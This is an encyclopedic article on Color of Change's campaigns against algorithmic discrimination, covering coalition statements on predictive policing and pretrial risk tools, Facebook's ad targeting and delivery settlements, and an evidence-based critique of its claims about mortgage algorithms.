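# Color of Change on algorithmic discrimination and accountability legislation

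## Color of Change and its first work on automated decisions, 2005 to 2018

Color of Change is a US civil rights organisation that campaigns, mostly online, for Black Americans. James Rucker and Van Jones founded it in 2005, in the weeks after Hurricane Katrina. Since 2014 it has also worked on algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system treats a legally protected group worse or produces worse outcomes for it. Lenders, landlords, employers, advertisers and courts use such systems to score or sort people. Color of Change argues that these systems repeat older discrimination and harm Black people most. It has pressed companies to change their systems and Congress to regulate them, notably through the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill dating from 2019 that would make companies assess the effects of their automated decisions. Much of its thinking predates the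 bill and appears in statements it signed with other groups between 2014 and 2018.

### An organisation built on email

Before Katrina, Rucker ran online campaigns at MoveOn.org, a progressive group that mobilised its supporters by mass email. MoveOn and similar groups responded to the hurricane by raising money for the victims. Rucker and Jones thought these groups should have been demanding that the government act, and the pair's first project was an emailed petition making that demand. A decade later, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Civil Rights Goes Digital*, the organisation had about 30 employees and more than 1.3 million members. In 2025, its incoming chief executive said it had 7 million members. Both membership figures appear to be the organisation's own counts. Because the group grew out of an email list, "member" probably means someone who has signed up or signed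 something, without paying dues.

Color of Change combines its petitions with private pressure on companies. In 2012 it campaigned against the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative lobbying group with corporate funders. ALEC had backed "stand-your-ground" laws, which widen the right to use lethal force in self-defence. These laws drew national anger after George Zimmerman shot dead Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager, in Florida. Color of Change emailed its members a petition asking corporations to stop funding ALEC, and more than 80,000 people signed within a few hours. The email did not name the companies, and Rashad Robinson, then executive director, was meanwhile meeting several of them in private. He gave them a deadline and published the names when it passed. Coca-Cola left ALEC within five hours, and nearly 100 other companies followed.

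Brandi Collins, a senior campaign director, told Rysavy in *The Color of Justice* why Color of Change chose its targets. Collins said that white nationalists do not care what the organisation thinks of them, but Silicon Valley does, because it wants Black people's money and data. Color of Change later applied the same reasoning to Facebook when it co-led an advertisers' boycott of the company.

Color of Change also lobbies, as a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may do so far more freely than a charity. In 2025 its members visited more than 100 congressional offices over a budget bill. Its technology lobbying began with internet access. It campaigned for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, which put it at odds with other major racial justice groups, as Rao (2016) noted in *Color of Change's Digital Activism Highlighted in New Profile*.

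Most of the money that Color of Change has disclosed in these accounts comes from foundations. Stanford Social Innovation Review reported that the organisation accepts nothing from corporations or political groups, and that the Ford Foundation had given it about $4 million since 2010. Ford is also one of four funders credited in *The Black Tech Agenda*, the technology platform that Color of Change published in 2022 and rewrote in 2024. The other three are the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Open Society Action Fund and the Omidyar Network. Pierre Omidyar made his fortune by founding eBay, so the rule against corporate money does not exclude personal wealth from the technology industry.

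Robinson succeeded Rucker in 2011 and stayed until 2024. In September 2024 a National Labor Relations Board judge found that the organisation had broken federal labour law by laying off staff in three rounds in 2023 without first negotiating with their union (Banks, 2024, *Nonprofit's Layoffs Were Illegal, NLRB Judge Says*). The judge ordered reinstatement and back pay, according to the union (NewsGuild, *Color Of Change Ordered to Reinstate Illegally Laid Off Workers*). Portia Allen-Kyle, who had become the organisation's first managing director in July 2024, took over as interim executive director. In November 2025 Color of Change (2025) announced a permanent successor, Nadine Smith, previously the founding head of the advocacy group Equality Florida. Smith became president and chief executive on 12 January 2026 and still held the post that November, when she appeared on a live web programme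 (Ryan and Smith, 2026, *The Tea with April Ryan ft. Nadine Smith*).

### Discrimination without race in the data

A company accused of algorithmic discrimination can often reply that its software has no information about anyone's race. Even if this is true, the software may still discriminate.

The lender gives each applicant between 0 and 100 points for income, debts and repayment record. It then deducts 40 points from anyone who lives in ZIP code B, because its old records contain more defaults there than in ZIP code A, and approves every applicant with at least 20 points left. Suppose that points before the deduction are spread evenly from 0 to 100 among both Black and white applicants in each ZIP code. The lender then approves 80% of applicants in A but only 40% in B, where an applicant needs 60 points before the deduction. Suppose also that three-quarters of the Black applicants live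 in B and three-quarters of the white applicants live in A.

| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Black applicants | 20 of 25 | 30 of 75 | 50 |
| 100 white applicants | 60 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 70 |

The two groups have identical finances and the formula does not use race, yet the approval rates are 50% and 70%. The ZIP code is a proxy, a variable that is correlated with race. Nobody at the lender has to have chosen the 40-point deduction. Software fitted to past loans could produce a similar one if borrowers in B had defaulted more often, possibly because earlier lenders charged them more. Deleting the ZIP code helps only if no other variable in the data, such as an applicant's school, provides much the same information.

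US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination here. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race or another protected trait. The lender would be doing this if it took 40 points off applicants because they were Black, or if it chose the ZIP code in order to turn Black applicants away. Otherwise, the complaint has to be one of disparate impact, which means that a rule is neutral on its face but burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification.

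The gap between 50% and 70% is only the first step in a disparate impact case. The harder argument is over whether the lender can justify it. The lender would say that the ZIP code predicts default. A critic could answer that the lender should drop the ZIP code and raise the cutoff to 40 points. That would approve 60 applicants in each group, which closes the gap and keeps the total at 120 loans. Whether this answer works depends on how many of those 120 borrowers would repay, which outsiders cannot find out without the lender's data. This partly explains why so much of the text in the statements Color of Change signed is about disclosure and testing.

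### Three coalition statements

ColorOfChange, as it then wrote its name, was one of fourteen organisations that signed the *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*. The signatories released the principles in February 2014 and meant them for companies, police and lawmakers, according to the Center for Media Justice (2014), which also signed them. The principles call for limits on high-tech surveillance, audits of its use, search warrants and other independent oversight of police, individual control over personal data, and a right to see and correct inaccurate records.

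Its remaining principle concerns automated decisions in employment, health, education and lending. The signatories wanted society to judge such decisions by their "impact on real people", which is the reasoning behind disparate impact, though they did not use the legal term. They warned that systems "blind to the preexisting disparities" between communities can easily reinforce them, and the invented lender is such a system. They were tentative about remedies, writing that independent review "may be necessary" without naming an agency to carry it out or a standard for systems to meet.

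On 31 August 2016, Color of Change and 16 other groups issued a second statement, narrower and much angrier than the first. It objected to predictive policing software, which uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. The ACLU's copy is titled *Predictive Policing Today* (2016). Upturn, a technology policy group, helped draft the statement, according to Upturn's *Predictive Policing Is Happening Now*, so Color of Change was probably not the lead author.

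The argument rests on the limits of crime statistics, which mostly document how police respond to the reports they receive and the situations they come across, and which miss many crimes. A forecast built on these records will direct officers to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and whatever they record there can enter the next forecast. The location of past reports has the same role here as the ZIP code did for the lender. The coalition cited decades of criminology to show that the data are weak. It gave no measurements from any particular product, so its statement supports suspicion and testing but does not establish how large the effect was in any city.

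The signatories did not demand an outright ban. They wanted vendors to disclose what data a system uses and what it aims to predict, and they objected to vendors who sought gag clauses or asked police departments to resist public records requests. They wanted independent experts to assess each system before any large deployment and throughout its use. They also said that a computer's judgment should never count as a further reason for a stop, search or arrest. Finally, they called for public audits of every system for disparate impact, with results by race and by neighbourhood. This was much firmer than the "may be necessary" of 2014, because it made an independent audit, a test for bias by someone other than the system's maker or user, a condition of using the software.

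The third statement dealt with people in jail awaiting trial. Under money bail, a defendant who cannot pay stays locked up. Reformers in several states had turned to pretrial risk assessments, which use data to estimate how likely a person is to miss court or face another arrest if released. In July 2018 a coalition opposed replacing money bail with these assessments. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* lists 119 signatories, including Color of Change.

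Their first preference was to end money bail and release most defendants without using the tools at all. For places that used them anyway, they set conditions:

- A tool may recommend release but never detention. Anyone it does not clear for release gets a prompt hearing, at which prosecutors must justify detention with clear and convincing evidence.
- Independent data scientists must revalidate the tool regularly, with input from the local community.
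- Defence lawyers must be able to inspect the data behind a client's score and challenge it.
- If an independent audit finds no measurable fall in the number of people detained because of the tool, the jurisdiction must withdraw it until someone has recalibrated it.

The coalition also said that no racial group should bear an undue share of a tool's errors, and it left each jurisdiction to choose how to measure this. Its statement names two measures. Predictive parity requires that a "high risk" label be right equally often for each group, and error rate balance requires that the tool make mistakes at the same rate in each group. In a hypothetical example, police rearrest 40 of 100 released Black defendants and 20 of 100 white ones, partly because they patrol Black neighbourhoods more. A tool flags 60 of the Black defendants and 30 of the white ones. It meets predictive parity because half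 of those flagged in each group are rearrested. But it wrongly flags 30 of the 60 Black defendants who are not rearrested, or 50%, against 15 of 80 white defendants, or 19%. When recorded arrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot in general satisfy both measures, so each jurisdiction has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept.

In the coalition's press release, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, one signatory, the Brooklyn Community Bail Fund, reported that New York City's tool had rated 88% of the fund's clients a moderate to high flight risk and had not recommended them for release. Yet 95% of the fund's clients made all their court dates. The fund had paid these clients' bail, however, and the release gives no attendance figure for defendants whom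 the tool rated low risk. Scott Roberts, who ran criminal justice campaigns at Color of Change, said in the same release that technological "solutions" would "continue to fall short" until the country addressed racism in the justice system itself.

Other opponents of money bail disagreed. Route Fifty's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018) notes that New Jersey and North Carolina had adopted risk assessments so that fewer people would have to pay for their release. Five groups of defence lawyers and public defenders had endorsed validated tools in May 2017, according to *Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), a joint statement that also raises concerns about existing racial bias. Both sides agreed that the data was biased, but they differed over whether a flawed score would do more harm than the cash bail and unaided judges it was meant to replace.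 The coalition's condition, that an audit show a fall in detention, is a reasonable way to test this.

### The case against neutrality

The 2018 signatories wrote that risk assessments are not "race-neutral", because every predictive tool operates within institutions and a society already affected by bias. Color of Change has since made the same claim in its own name. Robinson (2023) told senators in his *Statement to the United States Senate Insight Forum on Artificial Intelligence* that biased policing produces biased data, which algorithms then use to make biased predictions. In its 2024 agenda, Color of Change said that AI and other technologies are not neutral and that they "reflect those in power and the data used to build them".

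Robinson also suggested using AI to analyse patterns in policing and uncover bias, much as the 2016 coalition had wanted police to predict which officers were at risk of misconduct. The organisation's account of how past inequality can enter a score is sound, but it cannot show whether a given system discriminates, or by how much, because that depends on the data and how the designers used them.

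Allen-Kyle made the claim most pointedly in August 2025, when Color of Change (2025) launched a campaign on pay and prices set by software. Allen-Kyle called the idea of neutral algorithms "the evolution of colorblindness", a failed method for evaluating the systems that affect people's lives. On this view, removing race from an algorithm's inputs is no defence. The invented lender never used race as an input, yet it approved 50 Black applicants for every 70 white ones.

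## Discriminatory advertising on Facebook, 2016 to 2026

In autumn 2016, reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, bought a Facebook ad aimed at house hunters. Facebook let them hide it from anyone with an "affinity" for African American, Asian American or Hispanic people, ProPublica recalled a year later. US law forbids housing ads that discriminate by race, and the civil rights lawyer John Relman called the feature "massively illegal", according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Facebook first replied that its policies already banned discrimination and that it would move the "ethnic affinity" categories to another part of its ad-building tool. By 11 November it had promised to stop advertisers from filtering by ethnicity in ads for housing, jobs or credit, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016).

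ProPublica had tested ad targeting, in which the advertiser chooses who may see an ad. Facebook then decides which of those eligible users actually see it, a step known as ad delivery. Color of Change has criticised both but has said much less about discrimination in delivery, which is harder for outsiders to detect and harder to fix.

### The 2019 settlement on targeting

Civil rights groups, a union, workers and consumers brought five lawsuits and charges against Facebook between 2016 and 2018, according to the *Joint statement* (2019) that both sides issued when they settled in March 2019. Facebook agreed to build a separate portal for housing, job and credit ads. Advertisers using it could not target people by age, gender, "cultural affinity" or ZIP code, and had to accept a minimum radius when targeting by location, Insurance Journal (2019) reported.

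Color of Change was not a party to these cases. In its statement on the settlement, which its website misdates to 2018, it said it had repeatedly demanded that Facebook settle. Three months later, it credited the new restrictions to its "allies in the civil rights and fair housing legal community".

Facebook's Lookalike Audience tool let advertisers upload a list of customers and target similar people. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced it with a "Special Ad Audience", which ignored age, gender, ZIP code and membership of Facebook groups. The Brookings Institution's *Solving the problem of racially discriminatory advertising on Facebook* describes tests in which the change made little difference. The researcher uploaded a list of Black voters from North Carolina, then compared the resulting audience with a sample of voters that was half Black and half white. Black voters made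 up 83% of the overlap in 2020 and 76% in 2021, because Facebook's remaining data on people's behaviour still acted as a proxy for race.

### How Facebook chooses who sees an ad

An advertiser's targeting settings define the eligible audience. Each time one of those users opens a page with room for an ad, Facebook holds an automatic auction among all the ads that could go there. It usually bids on the advertiser's behalf, within a budget, and the highest bid does not necessarily win. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues give the formula:

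Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a user is to take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click for a job ad and lets every adult see it. Facebook predicts a 3% chance that one user will click and a 1% chance that another will. Leaving quality aside, the ad is worth 3 cents in the first user's auction and 1 cent in the second's. A rival ad worth 2 cents in both auctions will lose the first and win the second. If Facebook's predictions for this job tend to be higher for men, the ad will go mostly to men, even though the employer excluded nobody.

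Auction prices can also skew who sees an ad. If other advertisers compete harder for women, an ad with a small budget will lose more of the auctions for women. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested this by running one ad at daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at very low budgets and less than 45% male at high ones.

### The experiment on job and housing ads

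That study mainly tested whether an ad's content alone could change its audience. Two of its six authors worked at Upturn, the group that had helped draft the 2016 statement on predictive policing.

Facebook tells advertisers the sex and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. To infer race, the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race. They uploaded lists in which all the white voters lived in one set of media markets and all the Black voters in another. When Facebook reported that an ad had reached someone around Raleigh, for example, the researchers could infer that person's race from the list. They could not classify the roughly 10% of deliveries that fell outside the chosen markets.

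The job test used ads for 11 occupations, each with five versions showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or no people. All 55 ads ran at the same time for 24 hours with the same audience, bidding strategy, and goal of winning clicks, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers. They differed only in their content and the page they linked to. The housing ads also shared an audience and bidding strategy, and they ran for 12 hours.

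| Ad | Who saw it |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry jobs | 90% men, 72% white |
| Janitor jobs | More than 65% women, more than 75% Black |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% women |
| Taxi jobs | 75% Black |
| Luxury homes to rent | About 73% Black |
| Cheap houses to buy | About 51% Black |

Users' reactions to the ads do not seem to explain the skew. In a separate test, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so people saw a white square but the image data remained in the file. Across all US users, the ads with hidden masculine pictures reached an audience about 60% male, against about 45% for the feminine ones. People could not tell these ads apart, so Facebook's software was very probably classifying the images and predicting who would like them.

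The job ad results are weaker for race than for sex. The researchers ran the housing ads twice, swapping the markets used for Black and white voters so that regional tastes would cancel out. They used only one arrangement for the job ads, so if people around Raleigh were more interested in lumber work, that would look like a racial difference.

Every housing ad in the experiment reached an audience that was at least half Black. An ad with no housing content, which linked to Google, reached about the same share of Black users as the most skewed housing ads. The experiment therefore shows that Facebook sent different housing ads to different people, but not that it generally kept housing ads from Black users. The researchers wrote of "skew" rather than discrimination, and they cautioned that other advertisers' lumber or housing ads might have different results. They also could not see from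 outside whether Facebook's software used race itself or other data correlated with it.

### What Color of Change made of the evidence

Color of Change cited this study to federal officials twice in 2021, first in comments to the standards institute NIST and then in December before a House subcommittee. In *Testimony of Rashad Robinson, President of Color Of Change*, Robinson (2021) said that Facebook had let employers advertise only to men and let landlords hide apartment ads from Black people. He complained separately that Facebook's own algorithms discriminated "even when outside business interests are not using their tools to discriminate intentionally".

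The distinction is sound, but Robinson blurred it. He discussed Facebook's own algorithms only in terms of "ad targeting", without mentioning delivery. To support his claim about employers, he cited a dataset on ad delivery and a news story about Facebook showing men and women different job ads, which appear to be evidence about Facebook's choices rather than employers'. He also said Harvard researchers and others had demonstrated that racial discrimination was "coded into their programming". The Harvard work is probably the research that Brookings published, which tested targeting tools. Ali and colleagues could not see the programming. Both studies found racially skewed audiences, which is good evidence of disparate impact but does not show how Facebook's software produced them.

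Color of Change's other comments on ad delivery are brief. In June 2019 it said that Facebook must address bias in how it delivers ads. In a 2021 petition, *Tell Facebook to enact the full set of recommendations*, it noted that the government had charged Facebook with "both allowing and delivering discriminatory ads".

### The civil rights audit and the boycott

Advertising was one part of a longer campaign by Color of Change, which first pressed Facebook in 2015, after white nationalists had published Black activists' personal details. The group later demanded a civil rights audit and, according to its own chronology (Color of Change, 2020), discussed the idea with Facebook in person in November 2017. Facebook agreed to the audit in May 2018, a month after Senator Cory Booker questioned it about discrimination. Laura Murphy, a former head of the ACLU's legislative office, led the audit with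 Megan Cacace, a partner in Relman's law firm.

*Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) was largely a review of policy, covering elections, hate speech, staffing and privacy as well as advertising. The auditors consulted more than 100 civil rights organisations, but in the advertising chapter they mostly repeated Facebook's own account of what it had done. Unlike Ali and colleagues, they did not run test ads. They credited Facebook with keeping its promises on targeting. On delivery, Facebook had promised only to study the problem with outside experts, and the auditors wrote that meeting with experts did not match the urgency that civil rights groups felt.

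In June 2020, while the final report was pending, Color of Change joined the NAACP, the Anti-Defamation League and others in launching Stop Hate for Profit, which asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July. The boycott was about hate speech and misinformation more than discriminatory ads. Nearly 1,000 advertisers had joined by the time the organisers met Facebook's executives on 7 July, according to KQED. Robinson complained after the meeting that the executives had expected "an 'A' for attendance". Color of Change later put the total number of advertisers above 1,200.

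That August, Facebook retired the targeting categories based on "multicultural affinity", but it kept similar ones based on cultural interests. The Brookings Institution article compares an old category with its closest substitute. In 2020, advertisers who chose "African American (US)" could reach about 150,000 Black voters and 428,000 white voters a day in North Carolina. In 2021, those who chose "African-American Culture" could reach 142,000 Black voters and 109,000 white voters. Advertisers could therefore single out Black users more precisely than before the boycott.

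In its 2021 petition, Color of Change said that the boycott had "forced Facebook to publicly release the civil rights audit", but Facebook had agreed to publish it in November 2018 and released the first two instalments in December 2018 and June 2019, well before the boycott began. Color of Change had given the correct history on the day the final report came out, when it credited a meeting with Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer. That meeting followed the revelation that Facebook had hired a public relations firm, Definers, to discredit the organisation.

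There is better evidence that pressure from advocates helped bring about the audit and its publication. Murphy wrote that Facebook had not committed to publishing when the audit started and that pressure from advocates changed this. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also traced the audit to concerns that Color of Change had raised. The boycott might have hurried the final report, which Color of Change had expected by the end of 2019. The report appeared the day after the July meeting, but the timing is weak evidence that the boycott hurried it.

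### The demand to change Section 230

Color of Change also wants Congress to remove Section 230 protection from paid ads and targeting tools. Section 230 is the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for content supplied by others. Facebook relied on it in the cases it settled in 2019, arguing that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali and colleagues called this misleading, because Facebook itself decides which eligible users see an ad. Courts ask whether a platform has "materially" contributed to the illegal conduct, and the researchers thought ad delivery might qualify, but the settlement left the argument unresolved.

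Robinson asked the House subcommittee for "targeted amendments" that would make platforms liable for harm caused by content they profit from, and he backed the SAFE TECH Act, the Civil Rights Modernization Act and the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act. In his view, a company that sells content should be responsible for it, as a drug company is for its drugs.

Not all of Color of Change's allies agreed. The Leadership Conference, a coalition, urged caution in its *Statement to House Energy and Commerce Committee on Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2021), written for the same hearing, in case changes to Section 230 did "more harm than good". An exception limited to paid ads would partly address that concern, since it would not affect ordinary users' posts. It would probably matter most when an advertiser excludes people. When the platform's ad delivery excludes them, a plaintiff can already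 argue that the case concerns the platform's own conduct.

### The 2022 settlement on delivery

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development opened a complaint in August 2018 about Facebook's "targeting options and delivery processes", according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*. On 21 June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and announced a settlement the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, Reuters (2022) reported.

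The Justice Department alleged that Meta had encouraged advertisers to target housing ads by race and other protected traits, that its Lookalike and Special Ad Audience tools had used such traits to find similar users, and that its delivery algorithms had relied on them in choosing who saw housing ads. The department alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Color of Change's 2024 Black Tech Agenda describes the case as one about advertisers excluding people. It omits the allegation about delivery algorithms, which led to the most novel part of the settlement.

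Meta agreed to drop Special Ad Audiences for housing and to build what it called the Variance Reduction System. For each housing ad, the system compares each group's share of the ad's impressions (the times it is shown) with that group's share of all ad impressions among the eligible audience in the past 30 days. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If men and women each account for 50% of all impressions, but the ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%.

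When the variance between an ad's actual audience and its eligible audience grows, the system raises or lowers Meta's bids for particular users to reduce it. Meta does not ask users their race, so it estimates race from surname and ZIP code. The correlation with race that makes ZIP code a proxy also helps Meta measure the disparity.

The two sides agreed on targets in January 2023. Imana and colleagues list the share of housing ads that must stay within each limit:

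| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, verified that Meta met targets of this kind for both sex and estimated race from May to August 2024. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and did not run ads of its own. The review falls well short of the independent audits Robinson called for in 2021, which would expose what companies "want to hide".

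### Outside tests of Meta's system

Imana and colleagues ran six ads for products such as hair care, golf and university courses, each with and without a false label declaring it a housing ad, which switches the system on. They didn't use real housing ads because Meta can reject those that lack the label. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% with the system off and below 10% with it on. The variance by sex was usually below 5% even with the system off.

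The system therefore seems to work, although the test is partly circular. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The direct comparison for the hair care ad avoids this problem. Black users made up 60% to 65% of its audience with the system off and 43% to 44% when the researchers labelled it as a housing ad.

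Results for the same ad show how much the legal obligation mattered. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which it had no binding targets. When the researchers labelled the hair care ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55% to 60% Black.

Across all 36 pairs of ads, switching the correction system on cut the average number of people reached by about 10% and raised the cost of reaching each person by about 12%. In four of the six comparisons for the hair care ad, both groups saw it less. A landlord with a fixed budget may therefore reach a more balanced but smaller audience.

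Imana and colleagues found two further weaknesses in the targets. Because the targets count impressions, Meta could meet them by showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. And because every ad counts equally, Meta could leave the biggest campaigns uncorrected and still meet the targets. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers used a sample of political ads in which the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. They did not show that Meta had exploited either weakness.

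Researchers recommended exploring a budget split, in which separate portions of an ad's budget go to different groups. In their tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less. The 2019 settlement stops advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by gender, so an employer who notices that an ad is reaching few women cannot aim part of the budget at them. Meta would have to split the budget instead.

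The paper *Into the Unknown* (May 2026) describes Meta's system as still in operation but notes that it covers only Meta's own platforms and does not address skew by language, for example against Spanish speakers. The three categories that the system first covered did not include education ads, and *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) raised the concern that the delivery of these ads may also discriminate.

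The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would run through 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended that oversight, Meta no longer has to meet the numerical targets, but the Fair Housing Act still applies to its housing ads.

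## The evidence of harm presented from 2021 to 2024

Color of Change also objects to automated decisions outside advertising. In September 2021 it sent comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency preparing guidance on the risks of AI. Rejouis (2021), in *Comments of Color Of Change*, argued that algorithms harm Black people who seek mortgages, school admission, medical treatment and jobs. Robinson told senators much the same in November 2023 and added harms in policing and tenant screening. Color of Change's 2024 Black Tech Agenda, *Advancing Equity and Reimagining Technology*, gave further examples, including two wrongful arrests in Detroit.

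Most of these examples concern real harms or real gaps between Black and white people, but the documents often attribute gaps to software when their sources did not. They also misreport some of those sources' findings. Mortgages are the easiest area to check because most lenders must report their decisions to the government.

### Mortgage denials

Rejouis wrote that mortgage lenders were "80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants". The figure comes from The Markup, a news site that investigates technology. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) explains the method. From the more than 17 million applications that lenders reported for 2019, The Markup kept about 2.4 million. These were applications for conventional mortgages (those without government insurance) to buy a home the applicant would live in, and the lender had either made the loan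 or refused it. The Markup then used a regression to compare applicants of different races while holding 16 other variables constant, including income, loan amount, debt payments as a share of income, and borrowing as a share of the property's value.

Black applicants' odds of denial were 1.8 times those of white applicants. Odds compare denials with approvals, so this means denial was less than 80% more likely. If lenders refuse 1 white applicant in 10, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 1 to 5, or 1 refusal in 6 applications, which is 67% more likely. The Markup also described denial as 80% more likely, so the error did not start with Rejouis.

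A bigger problem is that The Markup had no credit scores. Lenders report them to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which withholds them from the public to protect applicants' privacy. The median score for Black applicants in 2019 was 694, almost 60 points below the white median. The American Bankers Association said credit history could help explain why seemingly comparable applicants got different decisions. Martinez acknowledged the missing data but noted that the bureau had found higher denial rates for people of colour after holding credit scores constant.

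The Markup could not isolate the effect of software either. The public data identify the underwriting program a lender used but omit the program's recommendation, which the lender can override. The 1.8 figure therefore describes lenders' final decisions, whether people or software made them.

Rejouis illustrated the problem with a Black couple, the McDanielses, and wrote that an algorithm had denied their application about fifteen times. Crystal Marie McDaniels was more tentative, saying the loan "seemed like it was getting rejected by an algorithm" in *The Secret Bias Hidden In Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*, WCCB Charlotte's copy of a story by The Markup. The couple had high credit scores and each earned roughly six figures, so the refusal is troubling, but one application cannot show how the software treats Black applicants in general.

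Robinson summarised The Markup's analysis accurately in 2023, saying that lenders were more likely to deny people of colour than white people with similar financial characteristics. The 2024 agenda misdescribed it as a 2019 report that found big banks using algorithms that denied Black people more often than white people "with similar credit scores". The Markup published the analysis in 2021, had no credit scores and did not test algorithms. The seven lenders it singled out for the widest gaps were six mortgage companies and a credit union, not big banks.

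### What confidential credit data add

Three Federal Reserve economists later obtained the missing information. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, with credit scores and the underwriting software's recommendations. The software belonged to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, and to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that buy and guarantee them. The software is not allowed to consider an applicant's race or neighbourhood.

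Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones. The economists asked how much of the gap remained after they accounted for the software's recommendation, and then also for credit score, debts, down payment, income and other details.

| Gap in denial rates, in percentage points | Black and white applicants | Hispanic and white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 9 | 3.1 |
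| Same software recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Same recommendation and other recorded details | 2 | 1 |

Even the remaining 2 points may overstate disparate treatment. Lenders also consider facts missing from the data, such as an applicant's savings. The software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than white applicants who looked identical in the data, which suggests that the two groups differed on some of these missing facts. The unexplained gap was also close to zero at the least strict lenders. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) still concluded that unequal treatment plays a smaller part than earlier research had suggested.

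This undercuts the agenda's claim that algorithms deny mortgages to Black applicants who are as qualified as successful white applicants. The software could still have a disparate impact, which the economists did not study. If lenders had followed the software, they would still have refused Black applicants about 9 percentage points more often than white applicants. As with the invented lender and its ZIP codes, leaving race out did not close the gap, and the dispute would be over whether lenders could justify it.

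### Interest rates

Rejouis wrote that Black and Latino buyers faced "between 5.6 and 8.6 percent higher interest rates" when a lender used AI. The figures should be in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. They come from *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the Era of FinTech* (2018), a University of California, Berkeley, study by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues.

On a $300,000 mortgage, an extra 5.6 basis points costs about $168 a year, and an extra 8.6 costs about $258. If Rejouis meant percentage points, the extra cost would be $16,800 to $25,800 a year. A more charitable reading is that the rate was 5.6% to 8.6% higher in relative terms, so a borrower paid about 4.2% or 4.3% instead of 4%. That would add $672 to $1,032 a year, which is still four times the correct amount.

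The Berkeley researchers used mortgage guarantee fees to rule out credit risk as the explanation for the higher rates Black and Latino borrowers paid. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee the loans they buy and charge lenders for this according to a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. A lender that sells them a loan has no credit risk left to price beyond that charge, so default risk cannot justify different rates for two borrowers in the same cell of the grid. Overall, Black and Latino homebuyers paid 16.9 basis points more than others. The grid and the timing of the loans accounted for 8.3 of these, leaving 8.6. Comparing borrowers with the same lender and in the same county reduced the gap to 5.6.

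The range Rejouis attributed to lenders using AI was for lenders in general. The gap at online lenders was 5.3 basis points, almost the same as the overall 5.6. Bartlett and colleagues suggested that lenders might be charging more to borrowers who shop around less, which both algorithms and loan officers can do. In the published version, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) again found similar gaps for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller gaps at online lenders for some FHA-insured loans. They estimated that the gaps cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year in total.

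More recent gaps may be even smaller. For 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained differences of 1 basis point for Black borrowers ($30 a year on a $300,000 loan) and 2 basis points for Hispanic borrowers ($60 a year), plus small differences in upfront fees.

The 2024 agenda said that mortgage algorithms charge Black customers more by using ZIP codes as a stand-in for race, citing The Markup. But The Markup's analysis tested denials, not interest rates. Bartlett and colleagues found larger rate gaps in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, so location may matter, but this does not show that an algorithm used ZIP codes to set the price.

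### Inequality inside the credit score

Controlling for credit scores removes most of the denial gap, but discrimination may affect the scores themselves. Bhutta and colleagues accept that differences in applicants' finances partly reflect discrimination elsewhere, such as in the job market. Someone who loses a job because of discrimination may miss loan payments and end up with a lower score, which a lender will treat as an ordinary sign of risk.

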